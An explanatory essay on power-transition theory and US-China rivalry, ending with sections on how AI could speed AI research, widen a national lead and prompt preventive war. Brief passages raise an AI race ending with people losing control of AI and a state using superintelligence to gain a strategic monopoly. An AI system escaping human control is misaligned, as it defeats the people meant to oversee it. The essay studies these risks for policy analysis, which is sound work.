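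In power transition theory, Organski and his followers set a threshold for parity and expect war only if the challenger is also dissatisfied. Allison sets no such threshold, and he takes it almost for granted that a rising state will want more influence. Levy therefore thinks the peaceful Anglo-American transition is a problem for Allison but not for power transition theory, which treats the United States as satisfied. But Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same roundtable, concedes that researchers have not fully worked out how to measure satisfaction.

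The two ideas also describe different paths to war. In Organski's theory, the challenger fights to change the international order. In Allison's, the ruling power grows fearful and both sides cling more tightly to their allies, until an outside event, such as the assassination at Sarajevo in 1914, draws them into a war that neither wanted. Allison gives more weight to fear and to third parties than Organski did, which seems an improvement. But this also makes the trap hard to disprove, because almost any crisis could count as the outside event. Hamilton and Fisher (2024) make a related complaint, that the trap oversimplifies older debates about what power is and how shifts in it cause war.

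### Xi Jinping's favourite Greek reference

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for more than a decade. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin-ABD rekabetinde savaşla sonlanan "Tukidides Tuzağı" kavramı öne çıktı* (2026) traces how his wording has changed. On a visit to the United States in 2015, he denied that there was such a trap but warned that great powers could create one for themselves through strategic miscalculation. In 2024 he told President Biden in Peru that the trap was not historically inevitable, and called attempts to contain China unwise and bound to fail.

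When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the trap and build a new model of relations between great powers. De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'*, calls the trap China's favourite Greek reference for relations with the United States. At the White House in September, Xi said that the trap "can be overcome". He added that competition should be healthy and have limits, and that the two armed forces should keep talking and improve crisis communication. Trump replied that the two countries could work together. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, notes that the summit brought no breakthroughs on trade, AI or geopolitical influence.

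Ryan Swan, a researcher in Bonn cited by Anadolu Ajansı, thinks Beijing repeats the phrase to present itself as a responsible great power, and that it regards the trap as an avoidable danger rather than a forecast. The phrase also helps China diplomatically because it presents China's rise as a fact and American fear as the problem to manage, which implies that the United States should make room. Xi received Allison in Beijing in March 2024. Harvard Kennedy School's *Thucydides Trap peace and rivalry* describes quarterly visits on which Allison has discussed ways of escaping the trap with Xi and his team.

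### Could the belief cause the war?

Chan fears that talk of dangerous transitions could make them more dangerous. The American Conservative's *Traps and Avoidable Wars* quotes a similar warning from Michael Vlahos, who thinks Allison gives a war with China "an aura of inevitability" and so makes it more likely. Despite its title, Allison's *Destined for War* denies that such a war is inevitable.

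In Thucydides's account, envoys from Corcyra told the Athenians that war with Sparta was coming and that they would need Corcyra's navy. Corinth's envoys answered that the war was still uncertain. The Athenians believed Corcyra, and their alliance with it helped bring on the war they expected. The Belfer Center likewise says that general fatalism about a coming European war encouraged German aggression before 1914.

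A simple calculation shows how such a belief can lead a state to attack. Suppose a state values lasting peace at 70, a war now at 50, and a war later, when it will be weaker, at 30. If it puts the chance of a later war at 40%, waiting is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 54, so it waits. If it takes the 75% from Allison's list as a forecast, waiting is worth only 40, so it attacks, as it would at any chance above 50%.

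The belief that war is inevitable gives a state a reason to attack only if it expects to do worse in a later war, and the belief matters less when any war would be a catastrophe. If nuclear weapons reduce the value of a war now to 5 and of a later one to 0, the state should wait unless it thinks the chance of a later war is above about 93%. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would have to be almost certain of war before fatalism alone gave them a reason to start one.

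Allison answers that leaders have to recognise a risk before they will act to reduce it. Xi's remarks give this some support, since in September he used the phrase to argue for military contacts and limits on competition. Diplomatic speeches are weak evidence of what a government expects, but there is no sign so far that either government has moved closer to war because of the phrase.

A more plausible danger is that the phrase affects ordinary policy. Hanania argues that it assumes a rivalry and so makes American restraint look naive, which helps to justify large military budgets. This criticism applies better to how some people use the idea than to Allison's own advice. Allison does not think the United States has a vital interest in who owns which island in the South China Sea, and he would consider limiting military exercises with South Korea in return for limits on North Korean missile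 tests. Chan also wants the United States to make room for China, and would go further by reducing American support for Taiwan.

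## How rising and declining powers treat each other

A declining state that considers preventive war has to guess how its rival will behave once the rival is stronger. Bargaining models usually assume the rival will take whatever it could win by fighting. Since about 2011, several political scientists have compared this assumption with how great powers have treated each other short of war. They found that some rising states spent heavily to support a declining one, and that most declining states cut back instead of acting aggressively.

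### When a rising state helps

Joshua Shifrinson set out what he calls predation theory in his 2018 book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*. The theory holds that a rising state's policy toward a declining state depends on how useful the declining state is to it and how strong the declining state's armed forces are.

*Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (Shifrinson, 2018) gives four conditions that make a declining state useful to a rising one, which is then likely to support it. Other great powers must threaten the rising state's growth, and the declining state must be located where it can help against them. The declining state must also have some prospect of recovery, and enough people in its domestic politics must want to cooperate with the rising state. Otherwise, the rising state has little reason to want the declining one to remain a great power and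 will try to grow at its expense.

A declining state's armed forces determine how strongly a rising state supports or preys on it. A predatory rising state will move slowly against a state that can still hit back. A supportive one will hold back help from a partner with strong forces, because that partner can look after itself and might drag the rising state into its quarrels. Militarily weak states therefore receive the most generous help from supportive rising states and the harshest treatment from predatory ones.

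| Strategy | Is the declining state useful? | Its armed forces | What the rising state does | Shifrinson's American example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Yes | Weak | Gives sustained, costly help to keep it a great power | Britain from 1947 |
| Bolstering | Yes | Strong | Gives limited help, case by case | Britain, 1945–46 |
| Weakening | No | Strong | Shifts the balance gradually and avoids a crisis | Soviet Union in the 1980s and in 1991 |
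| Relegation | No | Weak | Tries to push it out of the great-power ranks by means short of open force | Soviet Union, 1990 |

According to the theory, the usual advice that a declining state should put its resources into its army makes sense if the rising power has no use for that state. But a state that is useful to the rising power may get less help if it looks able to defend itself.

Support for a declining power doesn't always keep the peace. One of Shifrinson's examples is Germany's backing of Austria-Hungary before 1914, which encouraged Austria to attack Serbia.

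### Britain after 1945

Britain came out of the Second World War weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union but strong enough to matter to both. Shifrinson argues that American and Soviet officials still saw a world of three great powers, and that Washington and Moscow each wanted British help against the other.

In 1945 and 1946 the United States bargained hard over loans to Britain and refused a formal alliance. The British economy nearly collapsed in the winter and spring of 1947, and Britain could no longer maintain its military position in Western Europe and the Mediterranean. American help then increased sharply. Britain received $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in the Marshall Plan and had a say in its terms, and in 1949 the two countries became allies in NATO. The timing supports the theory, because American help grew as British strength fell. But American fear of the Soviet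 Union was growing at the same time, and that alone could explain much of the change.

More surprisingly, Shifrinson argues that Stalin at first tried to keep Britain strong, by restraining the French and Italian communist parties and staying out of the Greek civil war. He traces this policy to reports from 1944 and 1945 in which the Soviet diplomats Maxim Litvinov, Andrei Gromyko and Ivan Maisky expected Britain and the United States to become rivals. In early 1947 the Soviet Union even offered Britain a formal alliance. In his account, Soviet policy turned predatory only later that year, once Britain had clearly sided with the United States.

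The archival evidence fits this part of the theory badly. Introducing a set of reviews of the book in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, Larson points out that the Soviet Union was trying to undermine Britain in the Mediterranean at the time. It wanted a base on the Turkish Straits, and from September 1945 to October 1946 it kept demanding a share of Italy's former colonies. Litvinov himself wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union would need American support "to knock Britain down from her positions". Larson's simpler explanation for Stalin's restraint in Greece is that he wanted Britain to leave him alone in Poland. This is convincing, because a government that wanted a strong Britain is unlikely to have spent a year seeking a foothold on Britain's main sea route to Asia.

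Stacie Goddard, another reviewer, doubts that Soviet policy changed as much in 1947 as Shifrinson says. He counts the founding of the Cominform, an organisation of communist parties, as a move against Britain, but it could equally have been a way to tighten Soviet control of Eastern Europe after the Marshall Plan.

### The Soviet Union in decline

By the 1980s the United States had no other great-power rival that the Soviet Union could help it oppose. Under predation theory, the United States should therefore have exploited Soviet decline as far as Soviet strength allowed. Shifrinson finds that Ronald Reagan's government was more careful than its rhetoric suggested, because the Soviet army still had the advantage in Central Europe. Reagan's government relied on an arms build-up and on arms agreements that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States.

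Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and Soviet troops began to leave. According to Shifrinson, George H. W. Bush's government then pushed the Soviet Union much harder. From January to October 1990 it worked to bring a united Germany into NATO and opposed any security arrangement that might have preserved Soviet influence. It also turned down Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15 to $20 billion. By March American officials were exploring how NATO might expand into Eastern Europe. The pressure eased in 1991, when the Soviet Union itself began to break up and American officials worried about who would control its nuclear weapons.

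Waltz was probably right that a declining nuclear power need not fear invasion, but such a power can still lose a great deal. The Soviet Union had a secure second-strike capability throughout its decline. Its arsenal may have protected Soviet territory, but it did not save the Warsaw Pact or the Soviet position in Germany.

The documents on American policy can be read another way. Many of them are memoranda by officials at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Larson notes that these may not show what Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted. Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked for Bush on the council's staff, recall that Bush and Baker wanted Gorbachev to succeed and that the German public drove unification. Zelikow and Rice have an interest in defending their own record, but they also report that more than 400,000 Soviet troops were still in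 East Germany in early 1990. This is a problem for Shifrinson because, if those troops count as strong forces, his theory predicts gradual weakening instead of relegation. He can reply that Soviet leaders were unlikely to use the troops, but then measuring military strength depends partly on judging leaders' willingness to use force.

Usefulness is also hard to determine. Goddard objects that it depends on domestic politics and on whom the rising state sees as a threat, although Shifrinson presents his theory as one about material power. Japan is more useful to the United States when Americans see China as dangerous. In his doctoral thesis, *Dilemmas of decline, risks of rise* (2013), Shifrinson had used the number of great powers instead, which is at least easier to observe. In *Partnership or Predation* (2020), he finds that his theory explains the British and Soviet cases better than trade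 ties or ideology do. The theory seems to explain American policy well, but it explains Soviet policy towards Britain less well, and two declining states are a small sample.

Jeffrey Taliaferro, also in the roundtable, warns that pushing a state out of the great-power ranks does not guarantee that it will stay out. Russia partly recovered and resented how the Cold War had ended, a pattern that resembles Germany's after 1918. Taliaferro does not claim, however, that American policy caused Russia's later aggression.

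Shifrinson was fairly optimistic about China in 2018. China has Japan, India and Russia nearby, so it might want American help against one of them. If it did not, American military strength should still make it cautious. China and Russia have since moved closer together, which weakens the first reason but not the second. The theory doesn't answer William Wohlforth's question of when China's rise should lead the United States to support Russia instead of weakening it.

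### How declining powers respond

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent (2011) argue in *Graceful Decline* that declining great powers usually retrench, meaning that they reduce their commitments to match their shrinking resources. They can do this by cutting military spending, handing duties to allies or staying out of disputes.

They counted a great power as declining if it lost a place in the ranking by GDP and did not regain it for at least five years. This produced 18 cases since 1870. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their summary of the study, gives the main results:

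| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retrenched | 11 to 15 of 18 |
| War broke out close to the change in rank | 1 to 4 of 18 |
| Retrenched and later recovered the lost rank | 6 of 15 |
| Did not retrench and later recovered | None |

The ranges reflect cases that are hard to classify. Declining states were also about a quarter less likely than the average great power to start a dispute or be drawn into one. Over five years their military spending rose by 2.2% on average, compared with 8.4% for other great powers, so they usually slowed its growth rather than cutting it.

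The most important result for power transitions is that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. Copeland, by contrast, expects deeper decline to lead to harsher action. In their 2018 book *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent argue that war is seldom a good answer to decline, because a shallow decline isn't threatening enough to justify one and a deep decline usually has social and economic causes that a victory would not remove. The Phoenix factor, the tendency of even defeated rivals to recover, supports their argument.

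The book revises the list of cases to 16 and examines six closely. It calls a decline deep if the state's share of all great powers' GDP fell by more than four percentage points in five years. *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (马, 2020), a review from Peking University, notes that the two deep declines among the six fit the theory worst, so the evidence is weakest for the largest shifts. Russia after 1903 refused thorough reform at home, and France after 1925 couldn't build a strong enough alliance against Germany. The review also points out that Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 were unusually belligerent for declining states, though neither started a preventive war. These are the two powers Shifrinson studied, and both gave up large parts of their empires within a few years.

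### What the count leaves out

The claim that only retrenching states recover rests on very few cases. If 15 of the 18 states retrenched, only three did not. If the six recoveries had been spread at random among the 18 states, there was a 27% chance that none of those three would have recovered.

The list is also less varied than it looks. According to Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018), Britain is the declining power in six of the book's 16 cases, and Germany is the rising power in eight. Britain may just have handled decline well. According to the same review, losing first place matters far more than dropping from third to fourth, because the leading state sets the rules. Most of the cases provide little evidence about losing first place.

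A more serious problem is that a state enters the list only after it has lost a place. States fight preventive wars to avoid that loss, so the list may miss the wars that Copeland and Levy worry about. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, a generally favourable review, points out that it omits Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. Germany had not yet fallen behind, but its leaders expected it to. The low rate of war is good evidence of how states behave after they are overtaken, but much weaker evidence of how they behave beforehand.

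Zelikow also objects to using GDP alone. By that measure China never declined, despite the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution. China responded to the first crisis by attacking India in 1962 and breaking with the Soviet Union, but after the worst of the Cultural Revolution it sought better relations with the United States. A longer list of declines might therefore show more retrenchment and more aggression.

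Successful retrenchment can create a new danger. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. Its leaders had given way in several Balkan crises, but by 1914 they felt strong enough to stand firm in the next one. Russia's recovery also shifted the balance of power, which frightened Germany.

Shifrinson's theory suggests that retrenchment carries another risk, because it often means a smaller army. A smaller army is fairly safe for a declining state that the rising power wants as a partner, as the United States wanted Britain in 1947. But the Soviet Union pulled its troops out of Eastern Europe when the United States did not need it as a partner, and it lost its whole position there.

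### Powers that have peaked

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think both kinds of research overlook the most dangerous state, a rising power whose growth is stalling. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Hal Brands Thinks China is a Declining Power* (2023), Brands argues that once such a country expects its long rise to give way to decline, it takes big risks to improve its position while it still can.

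*China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) argues that China is now at the same point as Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Brands and Beckley developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Danger Zone*. As Responsible Statecraft (2022) explains, most people who fear a power transition expect the greatest danger around the middle of the century, when China might overtake the United States. If China has already peaked, the danger is much closer. Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, from the same period, says that China's growth rate had halved in a decade and would probably fall much further because of debt, foreign protectionism, scarce resources and an ageing population.

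Dissatisfaction could explain why a few declining states attack while so many retrench. Britain in decline had more territory and influence than it could defend, so it had things to give up. A challenger that peaks early is dissatisfied as it declines, because it has not yet received the gains it came to expect.

The historical examples, however, are less clear than they seem. Germany's economy was still growing well in 1914, and its generals were worried about Russia, not a slowdown at home. Japan in 1941 faced an American oil embargo that threatened to immobilise its fleet, a more urgent problem than slow growth. Brands and Beckley can reply that relative power matters most, but their claim is then close to Copeland's and no longer needs a stalled economy. Some powers have also peaked without becoming aggressive. Japan's GDP reached more than 70% of America's in 1995 at market exchange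 rates, then stagnated for decades. But Japan was a lightly armed American ally, so its case shows only that stagnation alone is not enough to cause aggression.

A slowdown is also a weak motive for war in the model of preventive war described earlier. Suppose a peaked state's rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy a fifth of all benefits. With δ at 0.9, the rival's chance would have to jump to more than 83% by next year to make war the better choice for the peaked state. If the rival's chance rose by only two points a year, even very patient leaders, with δ at 0.99, would have reason to fight only if they expected the rise to continue for about 22 years. Stalling growth seems dangerous mainly when leaders also see a deadline, such as a rival's rearmament or an embargo.

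China's growth has slowed since 2021 but has not collapsed. Official figures show 3% in 2022 and about 5% a year from 2023 to 2025, roughly half the usual rate of the 2000s. Some outside economists think the true figures are much lower. By the official figures, China's economy has still grown faster than the United States' after inflation, but its GDP has fallen further behind at market exchange rates. Chinese leaders could reasonably believe either that their country has peaked or that it is still catching up.

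China's behaviour so far does not look like a desperate gamble. It has held large military exercises around Taiwan and confronted Philippine ships in the South China Sea, but it has not gone to war. Its official military budget has grown by about 7% a year, close to the rate just before *Danger Zone* was published. This is neither retrenchment nor the sudden build-up one might expect from a government that thought its time was running out. A few years without war can't refute the book's warning about a whole decade, especially since American deterrence may have helped to keep the peace.

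If Brands and Beckley are right, trying to slow China's growth could be risky, because it might convince China's leaders that their position will only get worse if they wait, as the American embargo convinced Japan's leaders.

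## How large and fast a power shift AI could cause

If a rival's lead in AI grew into a lead in everything else, leaders could face a deadline that made waiting look dangerous. The argument that it would grow this way is that AI speeds up AI research, so the leading country pulls further ahead, and its better AI then brings faster economic growth and new weapons, which let it control its rivals.

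In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. He noted that the runner-up in past technology races was usually a few months to a few years behind. If AI went from human ability to superintelligence, meaning far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

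Bostrom wrote the speed of the change as a ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

Once AI does most of the work of designing better AI, the effort going into that work grows with AI's ability. If the difficulty of further improvement stays the same, ability grows exponentially, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. The first step of the argument therefore holds only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty.

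Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two degrees of military advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. They expect economic power to depend on how many advanced chips a country has, because AI running on chips could replace skilled workers.

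Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, told the US Senate in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, might shift power in two ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre writes that a decisive "wonder weapon" might appear suddenly, or that AGI might cause a "systemic shift" in the instruments of national power. A wonder weapon would benefit whoever developed it first, while the gains from a systemic shift would depend more on how well a whole country used the technology.

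### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first step comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the American company Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The same analysis gave 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the company's pace by roughly 70%.

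Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An explosion would also require the pace to keep rising beyond a doubling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Bostrom's formula gives steady growth like this when difficulty keeps up with effort. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability, so the steady rise could still hide an acceleration in the abilities that matter for national power.

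### The American lead in late 2026

The second step requires the leader to pull away, which hasn't clearly happened so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. The lag in cyber skills was about four months.

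Other people describe the same gap as almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%, the lowest on record. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview suggest how both descriptions can be accurate:

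| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models answer nearly all the science questions correctly, so that test can no longer separate them, but the harder tests show a wide gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that estimates of the lag in months depend on how one interpolates between models, because companies release them every few weeks or months and few have matching scores.

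Computing power is harder to compare, and good recent figures are scarce. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their list covered only a small part of the world total. China has made progress with much less computing power, which is a reason to doubt that chips alone determine who leads, but copying may explain part of that progress.

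The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Copying limits the gap, because a better American model gives Chinese developers something better to copy. It also means the size of the lead depends partly on American policy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it loses all access to computing power abroad.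 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A six-month lead can mean a small gap in ability or a huge one, depending on the pace of progress. If a follower reaches every level of ability six months after the leader, the gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last six months. The table measures that gap in months of progress at today's pace. In the last column, the leader's pace doubles at the start of each six-month period.

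| Time from now | Gap if progress is steady | Gap if the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 96 months |

After two years of doubling, the follower is still six months behind, but those six months now equal eight years of progress at today's pace. To keep the capability gap at its original size, the follower would have to cut its lag to about 11 days. Copying could help, but few organisations could steal or imitate a model, test it and put it to use that quickly.

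METR's estimate is closer to a single speedup than to repeated doubling. If both countries moved permanently to 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lead would be worth about 11 months of old progress and would then stop growing. Four doublings in a row would need enough chips, electricity and experimental results to support 16 times today's pace. The danger in the second step therefore comes mostly from continuing acceleration. If progress is steady and the lead stays at six months, neither side has much reason to expect a sudden change in its position.

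### From better models to a stronger country

Even an eight-year lead in AI research would give a country a smaller lead in national power, because inventions have to pass through procurement, factories and training. For example, a weapons programme might take five years, one for research and four for production and testing. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the programme still takes 4.1 years.

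The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a broader reason to expect delay in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that great powers gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through the whole economy than from inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standard parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers. Ding argues that countries spread such technologies more successfully when they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

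A simple calculation shows why the spread of AI could matter more than a short lead in inventing it. Suppose China's GDP starts at 65% of America's, its level at market exchange rates, and each economy grows by 4% a year until it adopts AI widely, then faster afterwards. The United States adopts AI first. The table shows China's GDP as a share of America's when China has adopted it too.

| Growth per year after adoption | China adopts 6 months later | China adopts 5 years later |
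|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 49% |
| 30% | 58% | 21% |

A five-year delay changes the balance a great deal, but a six-month delay barely changes it unless the boom is enormous. China might also adopt AI first even if American models remain better. The House committee believes China is deliberately using cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent. But it finds that these models are widely used across the American economy, so they help American firms adopt AI too.

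Ding's cases may be a poor guide if AI can do the work of the engineers whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the time it takes to build power stations and reorganise firms around the new tools would still limit the pace. Ding's account seems a better guide to the next few years than to a world in which AI can also build factories and robots.

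### From weapons to control

The last step needs military superiority that a rival cannot offset. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence could rarely achieve this in war. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even the best available plan is a gamble. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger thinks AI might do best in cyberwar, but even there he sees no reliable way for it to reach computers disconnected from outside networks.

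Countermeasures and resupply also limit how fast AI could shift power. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Any system that gave one army a large advantage would become the enemy's main target, so the army using it would have to replace its losses constantly and could fight only as fast as its factories could resupply it. Victory in battle does not guarantee control either. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

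This argument is persuasive about AI that directs forces much like today's, but less so about AI that designs new kinds of weapons and expands the industry that makes them, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Weisiger accepts that a military unprepared for modern war should not fight an elite opponent, as Iraq showed, so the disagreement is about whether a country behind in AI would resemble Iraq or a near-equal. A country six months behind at today's pace would be a near-equal. After several doublings it might not be, although nuclear weapons would still give it a way to resist.

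### How an AI shift would differ from industrial growth

Past power shifts mostly helped a challenger catch up. Since 1991, China's GDP as a percentage of America's has risen by about 1.7 points a year. An AI boom that reached the United States first would widen the gap. If the boom raised growth to 10% a year and reached China five years later, China's percentage would fall by about three points a year. With 30% growth, it would fall by nearly nine. China would then be the declining state, with a motive for preventive war. China's GDP is already larger than America's at purchasing power parity, and on that measure the 10% case would bring the two back to near equality, with China's GDP at about 103% of America's.

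A power shift caused by AI would also be harder to see. Governments publish GDP figures, and a rival can count steel mills from the air. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Companies also keep results secret, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is prolonged uncertainty about what rival states can do, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps makes a good point about uncertainty, but competitors usually have more to hide when they race harder.

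An AI lead might be much easier to lose than an industrial one. A rival could steal a finished model by copying a computer file, but it couldn't steal a skilled population or a railway network. The chips needed to run the model at scale are harder to take, so the rival might have an equally capable model but be unable to use it as widely. An AI lead might also become permanent. A state with a strategic monopoly could prevent its rivals from building their own superintelligence, and they might never get the chance to recover that Germany had after 1918.

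## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI lead

A government that expects its rival's lead in AI to become permanent has a motive for preventive war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined for RAND whether governments would act on that motive. They considered how relations between states would change as AGI approached, and did not address whether AGI is technically possible.

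In Burdette and Demelash's framework, leaders weigh what kind of power shift they expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, through either war or excessive demands from a stronger rival. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The final version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

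Although the state without AGI has more to fear, the finding on monopoly is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast. The earlier model of preventive war shows how much this difference matters. Suppose again that war destroys a fifth of all benefits and δ is 0.9. A state with a monopoly faces a rival whose chance of winning a war is 10% now and will be 50% once it has AGI too. Fighting now is worth 7.2 to the monopolist and the best credible peace is worth 6.4, so it attacks.

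In one example, a state without AGI faces an equally strong rival. If AGI is as powerful as some people expect, the rival's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 90%. Otherwise, it will stay at 50%. Fighting now is worth 4.0 to the state. If the state thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI is that powerful, peace is worth 4.7, so it should wait. It should attack only if it puts the chance above 83%.

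Neither state would attack if war destroyed half of all benefits, which helps explain why the absolute probability of an attack is low. Another reason is that nobody has a monopoly on AGI to defend yet. If followers stay about six months behind, a monopolist would have only months to decide whether to go to war.

### Why beliefs matter more than the technology

Leaders would have to decide whether to launch a preventive attack before they knew what AGI could do. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND study's finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces will think they have time to catch up. Weisiger doubts that AGI would make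 decisive victories easy and thinks preventive war over it should be unlikely if policymakers agree.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. It seems wrong to keep leaders ignorant of how powerful AI may become, but persuading them could make an attack more likely.

Neither government has so far shown much sign of expecting to be at the other's mercy. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most reports show Chinese experts expecting a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might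 see the danger too late to act.

American rhetoric is more dramatic. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Slogans about winning are weak evidence of what a government expects, but Chinese officials could take them as a statement of what America would do with a lead.

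The usual case for racing to build superintelligence is that it would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but that prospect also gives China a strong reason to stop the American project. If superintelligence wouldn't give such an advantage, there is much less reason to race. A race could also end with people losing control of the AI, or with power so concentrated that the winner's own democracy suffers.

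How much these dangers matter depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A state that races while its rival holds back gets 3, and the rival gets 0. In this trust dilemma, each state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If racing alone were worth 5, each state would do better to race whatever its rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who believe the winner will rule the world unharmed think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who take war and loss of control seriously have more room to cooperate, but only if they trust each other enough. Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to model the race and similarly finds that risks such as misuse or the spread of dangerous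 AI could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

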